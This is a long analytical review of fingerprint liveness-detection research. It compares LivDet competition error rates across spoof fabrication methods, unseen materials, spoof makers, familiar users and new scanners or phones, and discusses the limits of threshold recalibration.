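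Two JLW systems had the highest IAPMR in the competition, about 75% on the Dermalog ScreenSpoof data, but their published figures conflict. Their listed APCER is 40.24%, while the accuracy in the same rows implies an APCER of about 99%. The higher figure fits better with the IAPMR and with the 95.12% for the same company's entry in Challenge 2.

### A different result in 2023

The 2023 edition repeated the matched design with new materials. Entrants again received only cooperative spoofs for the Green Bit and Dermalog scanners, and the test again contained the same materials under both methods, with 1,000 images of each. Micheletto, Casula and colleagues (2023), in *LivDet2023*, give these APCERs for the six Challenge 2 entries on Green Bit:

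| Entry | Cooperative | ScreenSpoof |
|---|---|---|
| Contr1 | 23.13% | 1.57% |
| Contr2 | 43.83% | 6.13% |
| unina2 | 26.57% | 0.03% |
| unina3 | 31.23% | 7.60% |
| jiiov | 28.50% | 4.63% |
| jiiov_all | 17.03% | 38.47% |

Five of the six did much better on ScreenSpoof spoofs. Four of the six also did better on Dermalog, though by less. Of the 17 entries in Challenge 1, eight did better and nine did worse on Green Bit, and 13 did worse on Dermalog. The organisers noticed the change on Green Bit and left its cause to future research.

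The cooperative Green Bit spoofs may have been unusually hard to detect that year. The ScreenSpoof spoofs may also have been easier to detect, since print clarity and the maker's skill can vary between collections. In either case, a result from one edition does not establish how much harder ScreenSpoof spoofs are to detect in general.

The last row of the table is a useful comparison because jiiov and jiiov_all both came from JIIOV Technology. In *Boosting Generalization with Adaptive Style Techniques for Fingerprint Liveness Detection*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report training jiiov on the 2023 data and jiiov_all on both the 2021 and 2023 data. The extra data reduced errors on cooperative spoofs but raised the APCER on ScreenSpoof spoofs from 4.63% to 38.47%. They attribute the increase to a gap between the two datasets caused by unknown materials and scanners. Unknown scanners don't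 fit the Green Bit and Dermalog results, because both competition editions used the same two models. If the extra data was all cooperative, the detector may have learned more about the flaws of cooperative spoofs and less about more general signs of spoofing.

### LivDet 2025

In 2025, the organisers supplied no training data and had only three entries for the contact-based scanners. A separate contactless track contained no ScreenSpoof spoofs. The contact-based entries were UNIFESP, from a Brazilian university, Derm C, from Dermalog, and jiiov. Orrù and colleagues report the following Challenge 2 results:

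| Scanner and entry | BPCER | APCER, cooperative | APCER, ScreenSpoof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bit, UNIFESP | 2.17% | 15.40% | 28.07% |
| Green Bit, Derm C | 0.86% | 3.25% | 57.53% |
| Green Bit, jiiov | 1.83% | 6.61% | 48.84% |
| Dermalog, UNIFESP | 13.31% | 8.19% | 13.24% |
| Dermalog, Derm C | 1.83% | 1.24% | 40.27% |
| Dermalog, jiiov | 0.86% | 7.12% | 46.21% |

All six pairs of scanner and detector did worse on ScreenSpoof spoofs than on cooperative ones. UNIFESP's APCER less than doubled, while jiiov's rose about sevenfold and Derm C's at least 17-fold. Derm C also failed to process more of the ScreenSpoof images. On Green Bit, it failed on 9.59% of them, compared with 1.90% of the cooperative ones. In practice, a system would probably reject an image it can't process.

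Matching again gave limited protection. In Challenge 1, the complete jiiov system accepted 4.45% of cooperative attacks and 30.49% of ScreenSpoof attacks on Green Bit. For each method, the accepted spoofs made up between 60% and 70% of those that got past its detector. UNIFESP's low acceptance rates are weak evidence about the spoofs, because its system also rejected nearly every genuine user.

### Separating method from material in 2025

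These gaps are harder to interpret than the 2021 ones because the two kinds of spoof had only one material in common, latex. The cooperative spoofs used three materials and the ScreenSpoof spoofs used four. The higher error rates could come from the method, the difference in materials, or both.

Orrù and colleagues don't give a full table of error rates for latex, but they do give figures for a selection of the Green Bit images that they used in a separate experiment. Before any alteration, jiiov accepted 51 (8.4%) of 604 cooperative latex images and 304 (57.9%) of 525 ScreenSpoof latex images. The second figure is plausible, because jiiov's overall total implies that it accepted about 57% of the ScreenSpoof latex images if the selected images in the other three ScreenSpoof materials were typical. Most of jiiov's gap between cooperative and ScreenSpoof images therefore seems to remain when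 the material is the same.

The corresponding figures for the other two detectors look wrong. The same source reports that Derm C accepted none of the 525 ScreenSpoof latex images. But even if Derm C had accepted every ScreenSpoof image left out of the selection, it would have accepted only about 1,220 in total, and its overall APCER requires at least 1,385. For UNIFESP, the published figure is 1.3%, while a calculation like the one for jiiov suggests about 39%. ScreenSpoof latex is also the only material for which every figure is identical before and after the images were altered, so the "before" figures may be copies of the "after" ones. Without reliable figures, nobody can tell how much of the gap for these two detectors comes from the method.

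### Two error rates for one detector

On cooperative spoofs, Derm C's APCER was about 98% on both scanners in Challenge 1 but only 1.24% and 3.25% in Challenge 2. It still recognised nearly all live fingers in Challenge 2. On Green Bit, its BPCER was 0.59% in the first challenge and 0.86% in the second, so accepting far more spoofs in Challenge 1 came with very little improvement on live fingers. Orrù and colleagues nevertheless present the Challenge 1 result as a trade-off between the two errors.

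The other two entries had nearly the same APCERs in both challenges, so the cause is probably specific to Derm C. Dermalog may have submitted different programs to the two challenges, or one program may have written its scores incorrectly, but the published results don't settle which. The Challenge 2 figures are more credible for a detector from an experienced manufacturer, but any conclusion about Derm C, including how often its complete system accepted spoofs, is uncertain.

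### Whether entrants had already trained on ScreenSpoof

ScreenSpoof was new in 2021, at least to entrants who used only the official training set, but by 2025 it had been public for several years. In the declarations that the University of Cagliari required, entrants named whole editions of LivDet without specifying which parts they used. The 2021 and 2023 training sets contained only cooperative spoofs, but the test sets also contained thousands of ScreenSpoof images, so naming either edition doesn't show whether an entrant used ScreenSpoof images.

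| Entry | Declared training data | Could it include ScreenSpoof? |
|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | LivDet 2009, 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2017 | No, these editions came before the method |
| Derm C | LivDet 2021 and internal data | Yes, in the 2021 test set or the internal data |
| jiiov | LivDet 2009, 2011, 2013, 2015, 2021 and 2023, synthetic images and internal data | Yes, in the 2021 and 2023 test sets or the internal data |

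So UNIFESP is the only entry to which the method was definitely unfamiliar, and it had the smallest relative increase in errors. UNIFESP's data included the latent-print spoofs from 2013, but jiiov's did too, so those spoofs are unlikely to explain the difference between the two entries. UNIFESP was the least accurate of the three on live fingers, and a detector that rejects more images of every kind will tend to catch more unfamiliar spoofs.

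If jiiov trained only on the cooperative training sets, its rise from 6.61% to 48.84% is the expected failure on a new method. If it also trained on the ScreenSpoof test images from 2021 and 2023, none of which showed latex spoofs, the result is more worrying, because examples of the method in other materials would not have been enough.

In 2023, JIIOV's errors on ScreenSpoof spoofs rose about eightfold when the company added LivDet 2021 data to its training. That would be surprising if the added data had included nearly 5,000 correctly labelled ScreenSpoof images from the same two scanners, so the company probably added only the cooperative training set. It may have done the same in 2025, but the 2023 result is weak evidence of that, and JIIOV didn't specify it in its declaration.

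## New materials and different makers

The fabrication method is only one possible reason a detector might accept more non-cooperative spoofs than cooperative ones. The material may be new to the detector, a more skilled person may have made the spoofs, or the detector may have trained on some of the same people's fingers. Differences in material made the LivDet 2025 gap hard to interpret. Other experiments have varied the material or the maker but kept the method the same, and they give some idea of how large these effects can be.

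### Leaving one material out

The usual test for new materials is called leave-one-out:

1. Collect bona fide images, and images of spoofs in several materials.
2. Remove every image of one material from the training data.
3. Train a detector on the rest.
4. Set its threshold so that it rejects a small, fixed share of bona fide images.
5. Count how many spoofs of the removed material it accepts.
6. Start again with a fresh detector for the next material.

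In *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, Chugh and Jain (2018) ran this test with 12 materials on one optical reader. They trained 12 versions of a neural network, each on 4,743 bona fide images and spoofs made from 11 of the materials. They then tested each version on spoofs made from the remaining material and 1,000 other bona fide images. At a BPCER of 0.2%, the networks accepted 24.8% of spoofs made from the material left out of training. With all 12 materials in the training data, the figure was 2.8%.

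The second figure is essential because some materials are hard to detect even for a detector trained on them. A high APCER on a new material therefore doesn't by itself show that newness is the problem.

The APCER also varied widely, from 2.5% to 45%, depending on which material was left out. The 24.8% average weights each material by its number of images, so the largest class (1,160 images) counts 29 times as much as the smallest (40 images). If every material counts equally, the average is 20.0%. The ISO/IEC rule of taking the worst species gives 45%. The threshold is also somewhat uncertain, because 0.2% of 1,000 bona fide images is only two images.

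Leave-one-out testing can be too easy if a material similar to the missing one stays in the training data. Kolberg, Gomez-Barrero and Busch (2020), in *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Methods*, therefore left out whole groups of similar materials. Leaving out their 45 attack species one at a time would also have meant many experiments on very few images each. Their combined detector accepted 0.1%, 0.2%, 3.4% and 20.2% of the spoofs in the four material groups, at a BPCER of 0.2%. All 66 errors in the worst group came from one material. The detector used laser and infrared images from a purpose-built device, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary fingerprint readers, but they show how much the result depends on which materials the tester leaves out.

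A second weakness of leave-one-out tests is that the left-out images come from the same collection as the training images. *Mobile Contactless Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Generalizability and Explainability* reports equal error rates below 0.1% for every leave-one-out group but 4.14% on a newly captured database. A new database can differ in many ways besides material, most of which don't vary within a single collection.

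### Hidden materials in the competitions

Kolberg and colleagues trace tests on unseen materials back to 2010, when one group found much higher error rates for materials missing from training. *On the Robustness of Fingerprint Liveness Detection Algorithms Against New Materials* (Marasco and Sansone, 2011) then compared existing detectors on unseen materials, using data from LivDet 2009. Marasco and Sansone noted that earlier evaluations had assumed an attacker would use the same materials as the developer. Their data had only three materials, so with one held out for testing, a detector could train on two at most.

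LivDet itself took up the idea in 2015, when the organisers added two hidden materials to each scanner's test set. Ghiani and colleagues give results for three of the four best entries, at the threshold where each rejected 1% of live fingers:

| Scanner | Winner, known materials | Winner, hidden materials | Average of three, known | Average of three, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossMatch | 1.9% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
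| Biometrika | 12.6% | 20.4% | 21.4% | 32.4% |
| Green Bit | 15.2% | 23.4% | 42.2% | 50.8% |
| Digital Persona | 16.0% | 25.3% | 48.7% | 53.8% |

The winner's APCER was between 1.5 and 1.9 times as high on the hidden materials as on the known ones. The organisers concluded that none of these algorithms generalised to new materials, and that the size of the drop in performance was unpredictable because it depended on the material. But nobody trained a version that included the hidden materials, so part of the gap may exist because those materials are harder to detect. The scanner also mattered more than whether the material was new. On average, the three entries accepted far more spoofs made from known materials on the Digital Persona scanner than spoofs made from hidden ones on the CrossMatch.

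The 2015 competition for complete fingerprint readers produced the opposite result. The only entry accepted 11.09% of spoofs in known materials and 1% in new ones. Ghiani and colleagues traced most of the errors to the colour of one known material. The reader accepted almost every spoof in some colours but reliably detected those in others. Spoofs listed under the same material can evidently produce quite different sensor readings.

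From 2017, the training and test sets shared no materials, but some test materials were probably more similar to the training materials than others. In *LivDet 2017 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition 2017* (Mura, Orrù and colleagues, 2018), the training data contained Ecoflex, and one of the test materials was liquid Ecoflex. Every entry that could process the images detected at least 92% of the liquid Ecoflex spoofs on every scanner. For the other two test materials, the lowest detection rates were about 70%.

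### The missing glue in 2021

LivDet 2021 is the best-known case of a gap in the training materials. Its official training spoofs for both scanners were made of latex and a silicone. The three best algorithms had an average APCER of 17.13% on that year's cooperative spoofs, which the ScreenSpoof method can't explain.

Micheletto and colleagues suggest that the problem was a lack of glue in the training data. They describe the 2021 training set as the only one without a glue-like material, and argue that detectors trained on it never learned what such spoofs look like. (Their own list of materials shows no glue in the 2009 training set either, but that year's test also had none.) As evidence, they note that entries made more errors on the two glue-like test materials, Mix 1 and Elmer's Glue, than on the three silicones. They also note that Mix 1 had been in the 2019 test, where detectors whose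 training data included wood glue did much better on it.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the 17.13% is weaker support than it looks. The figure matches the average of three entries in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, two from Dermalog and one from Hallym University. Their average APCER was 31.5% on the Green Bit scanner and 2.7% on the Dermalog scanner. Only the Green Bit test contained glue-like materials, which fits the hypothesis. But the tests also used different scanners, one of them made by Dermalog, and Dermalog's additional training data may or may not have included glue.

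Megvii's best entry, which declared no additional data, rejected most glue-like spoofs despite the gap in the training set. It accepted 67 cooperative spoof images on Green Bit. Even if all 67 were glue-like, they would be only 4.1% of the 1,640 images in the two glue-like classes.

The organisers' experiment with new linear classifiers, each trained on one material and tested on the others, comes close to a test of the hypothesis, although they designed it for another purpose. On the cooperative Green Bit data, the average accuracy across the 13 detectors in Challenge 2 works out as follows:

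| Material in training | Materials in the test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Body Double (a silicone) | Mix 1, Elmer's Glue | 80.2% |
| Mix 1 | Body Double, Elmer's Glue | 91.8% |
| Elmer's Glue | Body Double, Mix 1 | 93.3% |

All 13 detectors did worst when trained on the silicone, so a silicone seems to be a poor substitute for glue. However, the first row is also the only one without Body Double in the test, and if Body Double is easier to detect, that alone would make the other two rows look better.

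Confirming the explanation would require training the same detector three times, once on the official data, once with a glue-like material added, and once with the same number of images of another silicone added. The people, maker and scanner would have to stay the same, and the test could not include any of the added materials. If missing glue was the cause, the second version should make far fewer errors on glue-like spoofs at the same BPCER, and the third should improve much less. If both improved equally, that would suggest the detector had needed more variety or more data.

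Newer detectors still make many errors on the 2021 data. *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* tested three existing methods at the threshold where each accepted 1% of attacks. Even among the images with the clearest ridges, they rejected between 23% and 73% of live fingers. The paper does not break these results down by material, so they don't show whether glue is the cause.

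### Materials that stand in for others

If training a detector on one material can help it detect spoofs made from another, developers don't need to collect every material. Chugh and Jain looked for such relationships among their 12 materials in two ways.

First, the researchers compared the materials themselves. They measured how each one absorbs ultraviolet and visible light, and how it absorbs infrared, then calculated the correlation between each pair of materials for both measurements. They also sorted the materials into three levels of elasticity and three of moisture. For each property, a pair scored 1 if both materials were at the same level and 0 otherwise. They averaged the two correlations and two scores to get each pair's similarity, and a clustering program then grouped the most similar materials step by step.

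Second, Chugh and Jain trained a network to distinguish 13 classes: the 12 materials and live fingers. The network describes each image with 1,024 numbers, which they reduced to three to plot the images and see which classes lay close together.

The two views sometimes agreed. Silicone and Dragon Skin fell into the same cluster, and in the plot silicone lay between Dragon Skin and the live fingers. A detector trained to separate live fingers from silicone will therefore tend to catch Dragon Skin too. But training on Dragon Skin might leave the detector's boundary too far from live fingers to catch silicone.

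In other cases the plot and the clustering disagreed. Two pairs of materials that seemed related in the plot joined only at the last step of the clustering, and Chugh and Jain suggest that other properties may be involved. One of their four measurements, moisture, was also not fully independent of the images, because they judged it from the contrast that a material produced on the reader. They note that a capacitive reader would require a different property, electrical resistivity. A set of materials that represents the others on one sensor may not represent them on another.

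They then chose six materials that seemed to cover most of the space around live fingers. A network trained on those six detected 89.76% of spoofs made from the other six, only slightly less than the 90.97% detected by networks trained on 11 materials.

The result is useful to anyone with a limited budget, but it doesn't show that the same six materials would prepare a detector for a thirteenth. Chugh and Jain chose the set after seeing the results on the same data, and it includes the five materials that had been hardest to detect when left out. The six test materials were relatively easy, with detection rates of at least 86% in the original experiment. A stricter test would fix the set before collecting new materials. Chugh and Jain later tried to fill the gaps between known materials with synthetic images in *Fingerprint Spoof Generalization* (2019).

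### Makers of different skill

The same material can give different results in different competitions. Liquid Ecoflex spoofs were very easy to detect in 2017 but about as easy as spoofs made from other materials in 2019. Micheletto and colleagues attribute the change partly to differences between the detectors and partly to the 2017 test, in which a novice had made some of the spoofs and some of the people also appeared in the training data.

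Both were deliberate. One person made the 2017 training spoofs and two others made the test spoofs, because a real attacker is unlikely to be the person who trained the system. All the spoofs were cooperative. The test set had three parts:

- spoofs by an experienced maker, copied from people who were also in the training data
- spoofs by the same experienced maker, copied from new people
- spoofs by a novice, copied from new people

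The experienced maker had worked on several earlier editions, while the novice was taking part for the first time. Both followed the same protocol and used the same materials. Orrù, Tuveri and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of "User-Specific Effect" and Impact of Operator Skills*, compared the equal error rates of the competition's algorithms on each part:

| Type of detector | Experienced maker, people from training | Experienced maker, new people | Novice, new people |
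|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 2.6% | 8.1% | 6.5% |
| Hand-designed features | 5.7% | 12.5% | 10.8% |

The last two columns show the effect of the maker. The error was higher with the experienced maker than with the novice, by 1.6 percentage points for neural networks and 1.7 points for hand-designed detectors. Orrù and colleagues conclude that skill heavily affects performance, which seems strong for a difference of this size, since the novice's spoofs still produced at least four-fifths of the expert's error rate.

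The study also had only one person at each level of skill. The two makers may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they pressed, and two novices might differ from each other as much as a novice does from an expert. Researchers would need several makers at each level to separate the effect of skill from other differences between individuals.

The makers also presented their own spoofs to the sensors, so skill here includes handling the spoof as well as making it. Orrù and colleagues think part of the expert's advantage came from handling. The two makers' results were similar on the Green Bit scanner, which has a large surface and is easy to use, but differed more on the two smaller sensors.

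### Fingers the detector has seen before

In the first two columns of the table, the maker is the same but the people differ. When the people were new, the equal error rate rose by 5.5 points for neural networks, from 2.6% to 8.1%, and by 6.8 points for hand-designed detectors. So whether the person was new to the detector mattered three to four times as much as which of the two makers made the spoof.

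Orrù and colleagues call this the user-specific effect. Skin texture and ridge curves vary between people, and a detector trained on someone's fingers has learned something about how that person's live prints look. Every part of the test used new materials, so the networks weren't just recognising spoofs from training. The study doesn't establish whether the benefit comes from training on the same person or only from training on the same finger.

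In a laboratory test, this familiarity is usually a flaw because it makes a detector look better than it would be on new people. Orrù and colleagues mention early studies in which error rates fell for no apparent reason when the same people were in the training and test sets. In some products, however, familiarity is an advantage. A phone stores its owner's enrolled fingerprint, which its detector could use. A border checkpoint may have no earlier data on a traveller, so testing on new people is fairer there.

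The competition's first report shows how easily the two effects can be confused. Mura and colleagues compared people from the training data with new people, but the new people's spoofs included some made by the novice. Accuracy for familiar people was better on live images, as expected, but worse on spoofs, which they attributed to the makers' different levels of expertise. When the later analysis excluded the novice's spoofs, the benefit of familiarity became clear.

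### Confounded comparisons

A comparison of cooperative and non-cooperative spoofs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a laboratory tests a neural network on cooperative spoofs of people who were in its training data, and on non-cooperative spoofs of strangers. If the 2017 averages apply, the error rates would be 2.6% for the cooperative spoofs and 8.1% for the non-cooperative ones, even with no effect from the fabrication method. A reader could easily mistake this threefold gap for evidence that non-cooperative spoofs are harder to detect.

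Who makes the spoofs can also shift the result in the opposite direction. If an expert made the cooperative spoofs and a novice made the non-cooperative ones, all from new people, the same averages would give 8.1% and 6.5%, respectively. The non-cooperative spoofs would then appear slightly safer for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

LivDet 2021 avoided two of these problems, since both kinds of spoof used the same materials and the people in the test set were not in the official training set. It is less clear whether the makers were equally skilled. Having the same person make both kinds would not fully solve this, because skill may be specific to a method. By 2016 the LivDet laboratories had made more than 50,000 spoofs, according to Ghiani and colleagues, and most of their datasets came from direct impressions. Someone with that experience could still have been new to working from photographs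 of latent prints.

Detectors may also perform better on spoofs from a maker whose work was in their training data. The 2017 results don't show how large this effect is, because neither of the test makers had made the training spoofs. In a 2022 experiment, Casula and colleagues added spoofs from requested prints to the training data, and errors on everyday marks fell sharply. If the same people made both sets of spoofs, some of the improvement may have come from the detector learning their habits, and that part would be lost against an unfamiliar attacker.

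## New sensors

A new sensor changes the images of both real fingers and spoofs, whereas a new material, maker or fabrication method changes only the images of spoofs. A detector may therefore start to reject legitimate users, accept more attacks, or both.

### What a sensor changes in an image

An optical contact scanner mainly records where the ridges touch the glass, at a fixed scale. The two in LivDet 2025 produce images of 500 by 500 pixels at 500 dots per inch. A phone camera instead takes a colour photograph of the whole fingertip, at a scale that depends on the finger's distance from the camera.

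On a contact scanner, friction against the glass also stretches the skin (Purnapatra, Rezaie and colleagues, 2023, *Liveness Detection Competition*), and moisture, dirt or the previous user's print can spoil the image. Contactless capture avoids these problems, but the finger's angle, the lighting and the background vary more, and the ridges stand out less. A camera also can't perform some of the checks that a contact scanner can, such as measuring the skin's electrical impedance.

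Software then alters the photograph before the detector receives it. The phone applies its own processing, such as night mode and anti-shake, and the fingerprint app adds more. In *COLFISPOOF*, Kolberg, Priesnitz and colleagues describe an app that finds the hand by its colour, separates and crops the fingers, rescales them to resemble 500-dpi prints, turns them upright, converts them to grey and increases the contrast. It discards images that are not sharp enough and keeps the best of five. The capture software also unintentionally blocked a few kinds of spoof, which never produced a usable image.

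Any of these steps could cause a detector to make errors. Suppose it has learned to treat fine texture, such as pores, as a sign of live skin. A camera that blurs this texture would lower the scores of real fingers, so the detector would reject more users. A camera that sharpens images heavily might add fine texture to spoofs, so the detector would accept more attacks.

### A detector that rejected almost everyone

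The contactless track of LivDet 2025 received one entry, Derm CL, from Dermalog. Orrù and colleagues tested it on bona fide images and cooperative spoofs from four phones:

| Phone | Bona fide images | Spoof images | BPCER | APCER | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 7 | 592 | 4,864 | 1.35% | 3.41% | 96.81% |
| iPhone X | 477 | 4,856 | 0.84% | 4.37% | 95.95% |
| Galaxy S7 | 788 | 367 | 0.00% | 0.55% | 99.83% |
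| Huawei P20 Pro | 720 | 828 | 93.47% | 0.12% | 56.46% |

On the Huawei, Derm CL accepted only one of the 828 spoof images, its lowest APCER on any phone. But it also rejected 673 of the 720 images of real fingers, too many for the system to be usable.

The detector rejected nearly every bona fide image in the Huawei set, so its 56% accuracy does not mean that it was wrong about half the time on both kinds of image. A program that rejected every image would have scored 53.5%, the share of spoofs in that set. The same two error rates would give an accuracy of about 91.5% with the iPhone X's mix of images, where ten in eleven are spoofs, and about 36% with the Galaxy's mix, where most are bona fide. The detector would therefore appear to work well on the iPhone X's mix despite turning away nearly every user.

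Averaging also makes the Huawei's failure harder to see. The published overall accuracy of 87.26% is the unweighted mean of the four phones' accuracies. Pooling all the images would raise it to about 92%, because only about a ninth of them came from the Huawei. In the test of the complete system, which used only the Huawei, the FNMR was 97.66% but the accuracy was 80.34%. Four-fifths of the comparisons were attacks or different people's fingers, so a system that rejected everything would have been 80% accurate.

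### Whether the phone was really new

Orrù and colleagues attribute the drop to the Huawei's absence from the training data, which included the other phones. They describe the test on those phones as effectively "intra-dataset", so the good results may also be partly due to the training and test data sharing a laboratory and conditions.

However, the Huawei was probably not entirely unseen in training. Dermalog declared three sources of training data: an earlier LivDet contactless dataset, internal data, and COLFISPOOF, a public collection of 7,200 attack images of 72 species. Kolberg and colleagues took the COLFISPOOF images with a Galaxy S9+ and a Huawei P20 Pro. They left out bona fide images for privacy reasons and used computer-generated ridge patterns, so the spoofs copy no real person's fingerprints and have no place on the scale of cooperation.

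Unless Dermalog's internal data included real fingers photographed with the same Huawei model, every Huawei image in training was an attack. Derm CL could then have learned to treat the look of that phone's images as a sign of a spoof. This is an inference, but it fits the error rates well. Kolberg and colleagues warn that a detector may similarly learn differences in background or image size if the bona fide images come from another collection. They recommend cropping every image to the centre of the fingertip.

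An experiment by Priesnitz, Casula and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile Contactless Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, lends the inference some support. They trained four neural networks on COLFISPOOF attacks combined with one of three sets of bona fide images, and tested them on a new database of real fingers and spoofs. The attack images in training and the test data stayed the same, so only the bona fide training images differed:

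- One set had 1,360 images, taken with the same kind of capture app as the attacks and the test data. The best single network had an equal error rate of 5.99%.
- The other two sets had 4,096 and 16,175 images, taken with phones' ordinary photo apps. The best equal error rate was 15.04%, and the networks classified most of the real fingers in the test as attacks.

The smallest set gave the best results, presumably because it matched the capture process. In the larger sets, the capture process differed between the two training classes, and the networks could have used this difference to tell the classes apart. In the test, the real fingers had gone through the process that the networks associated with attacks. The networks already worked on cropped images, so cropping evidently doesn't remove every clue.

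One result suggests that Derm CL does not rely solely on which phone took the image. The earlier LivDet contactless dataset lists the Galaxy S7 as a source of live images but not of physical spoofs. If the detector had learned only which phones go with which class, it should have accepted spoofs photographed with the Galaxy, but it rejected 365 of 367. However, those spoofs were all made of one material, and Dermalog's internal data may have included other spoofs photographed with that phone.

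There are other possible causes. The University of Cagliari collected the Huawei images and Clarkson University the rest, so the people, lighting and backgrounds differed as well as the phone. Derm CL also has a network that checks the shape of the fingertip, and this network may have rejected real fingers because the images were cropped in an unfamiliar way. Photographing the same people with all four phones in one laboratory would separate the effect of the phone from that of the collection site.

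### Other tests across phones

The earlier dataset comes from the 2023 noncontact competition, which Dermalog's algorithm won with an APCER of 11.35% and a BPCER of 0.62%. Most of its errors on attacks involved 1,000 computer-generated fingertip images, which Purnapatra and colleagues say could count as injected data rather than presentations. Without them, the APCER would be about 1.7%. The training and test images came from largely the same phone models, so these figures are a poor guide to performance on a new model.

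A second part of the competition is more useful here because the organisers installed each entrant's complete app on two phones, an older Galaxy S9 and a newer Galaxy A71. Dermalog's app did worse on the newer phone by both measures. Its BPCER rose from 24.07% (65 rejections in 270 genuine attempts) to 43.34% (117 rejections), and its average APCER rose from 2.70% to 5.40%. The better of Tech5's two apps rejected three genuine attempts on the older phone and six on the newer one.

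All three apps accepted more printed photographs on the newer phone but hardly any overlays worn on the fingertip. Purnapatra and colleagues conclude that newer phones are better at detecting overlays, probably because of their cameras. There is little evidence for this. In roughly 930 tests on each phone, the apps wrongly accepted about nine overlays on the older phone and one on the newer.

Vurity, Marasco and colleagues (2025), in *ColFigPhotoAttnNet*, trained eight neural networks on images from one phone and tested them on another. They report the BPCER at the threshold where each network accepts 5% of attacks. The figures for their own network, which did best in most of the tests, were:

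| Training phone | Tested on iPhone 13 Pro | Tested on Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 13 Pro | 12.78% | 65.78% |
| Pixel 3 | 37.96% | 20.24% |

The errors tripled in both directions when the phone changed. Performance seemed to carry over much better between two older phones, a OnePlus and a Nokia, with BPCERs of 3.09% and 11.22%. Vurity and colleagues suggest that newer cameras make it harder to generalise, but the OnePlus and Nokia sets share the same bona fide images, taken with an iPhone 5. Only the spoof images, taken with the named phones, change from one set to the other. Because every real finger was photographed with a different camera than the spoofs, a network could do well by recognising the iPhone 5.

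### Changing contact scanners

Contact scanners of the same type vary less than phones, and organisations usually choose them in advance. *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* therefore treats new materials as a more practical test than new sensors. That seems fair for a border checkpoint with its own scanners, but a phone app has to work on whatever phone the customer owns.

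In one of two tests on LivDet 2021 data, the paper trains its network on all the images from one scanner and tests it on all those from the other. The network's average error was 2.23% on the Dermalog scanner and 5.17% on the Green Bit, compared with 6.28% to 14.82% for three earlier methods. The two scanners' image sets shared two materials and the ScreenSpoof method, which made the test easier than it would have been with entirely different spoofs.

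The other test used the official training set from one scanner and the official test set from the other, so the materials were also new, and half of the spoofs were made by a new method. The average errors rose to 9.87% and 9.09%. When the training data included data from the test scanner, the same network averaged errors of about 5.5% for Dermalog and 3.5% for Green Bit on the same test sets. The unfamiliar scanner therefore seems to have added four to six percentage points to the error already caused by the new materials and method.

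### LivDet 2023 and the undisclosed scanners

LivDet 2023 also tested what developers can do with only bona fide images from a scanner. Besides training data for the familiar Green Bit and Dermalog scanners, the organisers supplied 1,250 bona fide images from each of two other scanners, but no spoofs and no information about the devices. The two scanners were an optical one from Jenetric and one from Integrated Biometrics that the organisers class as "hybrid".

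Across the 17 entries in Challenge 1, Micheletto and colleagues report an average APCER of 14.91% on the known scanners and 39.58% on the undisclosed ones. The ScreenSpoof method, used for all the spoofs on the undisclosed scanners, doesn't explain the gap, because its spoofs also averaged about 15% on the known scanners. Most of the gap comes from the Integrated Biometrics scanner, where the average was about 54%. On the Jenetric scanner it was about 25%, not far above the 21% for ScreenSpoof spoofs on Green Bit, a known scanner. One of the two materials in the Integrated Biometrics test appeared nowhere else, so the device may not be the only cause.

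The individual entries failed in different ways. Each cell gives the BPCER followed by the APCER for ScreenSpoof spoofs:

| Entry | Trained on the new scanners' bona fide images? | Green Bit | Jenetric | Integrated Biometrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS_W | No | 0.03% / 0.48% | 10.41% / 0.00% | 20.31% / 1.54% |
| S_cls | Apparently not | 0.03% / 28.69% | 3.28% / 13.80% | 3.70% / 8.50% |
| S_knn | Yes | 0.03% / 28.69% | 1.55% / 16.71% | 5.68% / 0.85% |
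| jiiov | Yes | 2.68% / 4.81% | 0.32% / 52.09% | 1.08% / 37.55% |
| unina1 | Apparently not | 0.00% / 40.40% | 5.71% / 11.37% | 0.00% / 100.00% |

CIS_W, from Peking University, still caught nearly all the spoofs but rejected up to a fifth of real fingers. On the Integrated Biometrics scanner, unina1 accepted every image, real or fake. Its accuracy was 60%, close to Derm CL's 56% on the Huawei, although Derm CL failed by rejecting real images rather than accepting fakes.

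The jiiov entry rejected fewer real fingers on the new scanners than on Green Bit, but its APCER rose from about 5% to between 38% and 52%. All its training images from the new scanners showed real fingers, so it may have learned to associate those scanners with real fingers. The reverse probably happened to Derm CL with the Huawei.

Training on the additional bona fide images doesn't always make a detector worse. S_cls and S_knn, also from Peking University, have identical error rates on Green Bit and probably share most of their design. S_knn, which used the additional images, accepted slightly more spoofs than S_cls on the Jenetric scanner but only a tenth as many on the Integrated Biometrics one.

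In Challenge 2, the average APCER on the undisclosed scanners was close to 50%, but all six entries rejected fewer than 5% of real fingers. Micheletto and colleagues' comparison to a coin toss is too harsh, because a coin would have rejected half of the real fingers. The organisers had added the undisclosed scanners partly to encourage detectors trained only on bona fide images, but no entrant in either challenge reported using one.

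### What recalibration can repair

The simplest response to a new sensor is to keep the trained detector and adjust its threshold. Orrù and colleagues suggest calibrating for each device after Derm CL's failure. An operator can set the threshold for a chosen BPCER using only bona fide images from the new sensor, which are fairly easy to collect.

Suppose that a threshold of 50 works well on the old sensor, but that live fingers score between 40 and 60 on the new one, so the detector rejects about half of them. The operator lowers it to 40, and real users can get in again. What happens to attacks depends on scores that the operator has not measured:

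| Spoof scores on the new sensor | APCER at a threshold of 50 | APCER at a threshold of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 35 to 55, evenly spread | 25% | 75% |

The bona fide images are the same in both rows, so the operator can't use them to determine which row applies. Recalibrating on them restores the intended BPCER, but the APCER remains unknown until somebody presents spoofs to the new sensor.

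Testing with bona fide images may also fail to reveal a problem with the detector. On the Integrated Biometrics scanner, jiiov's BPCER was 1.08%, so an operator aiming for 1% would leave the threshold almost unchanged, and the detector would still accept more than a third of the attacks.

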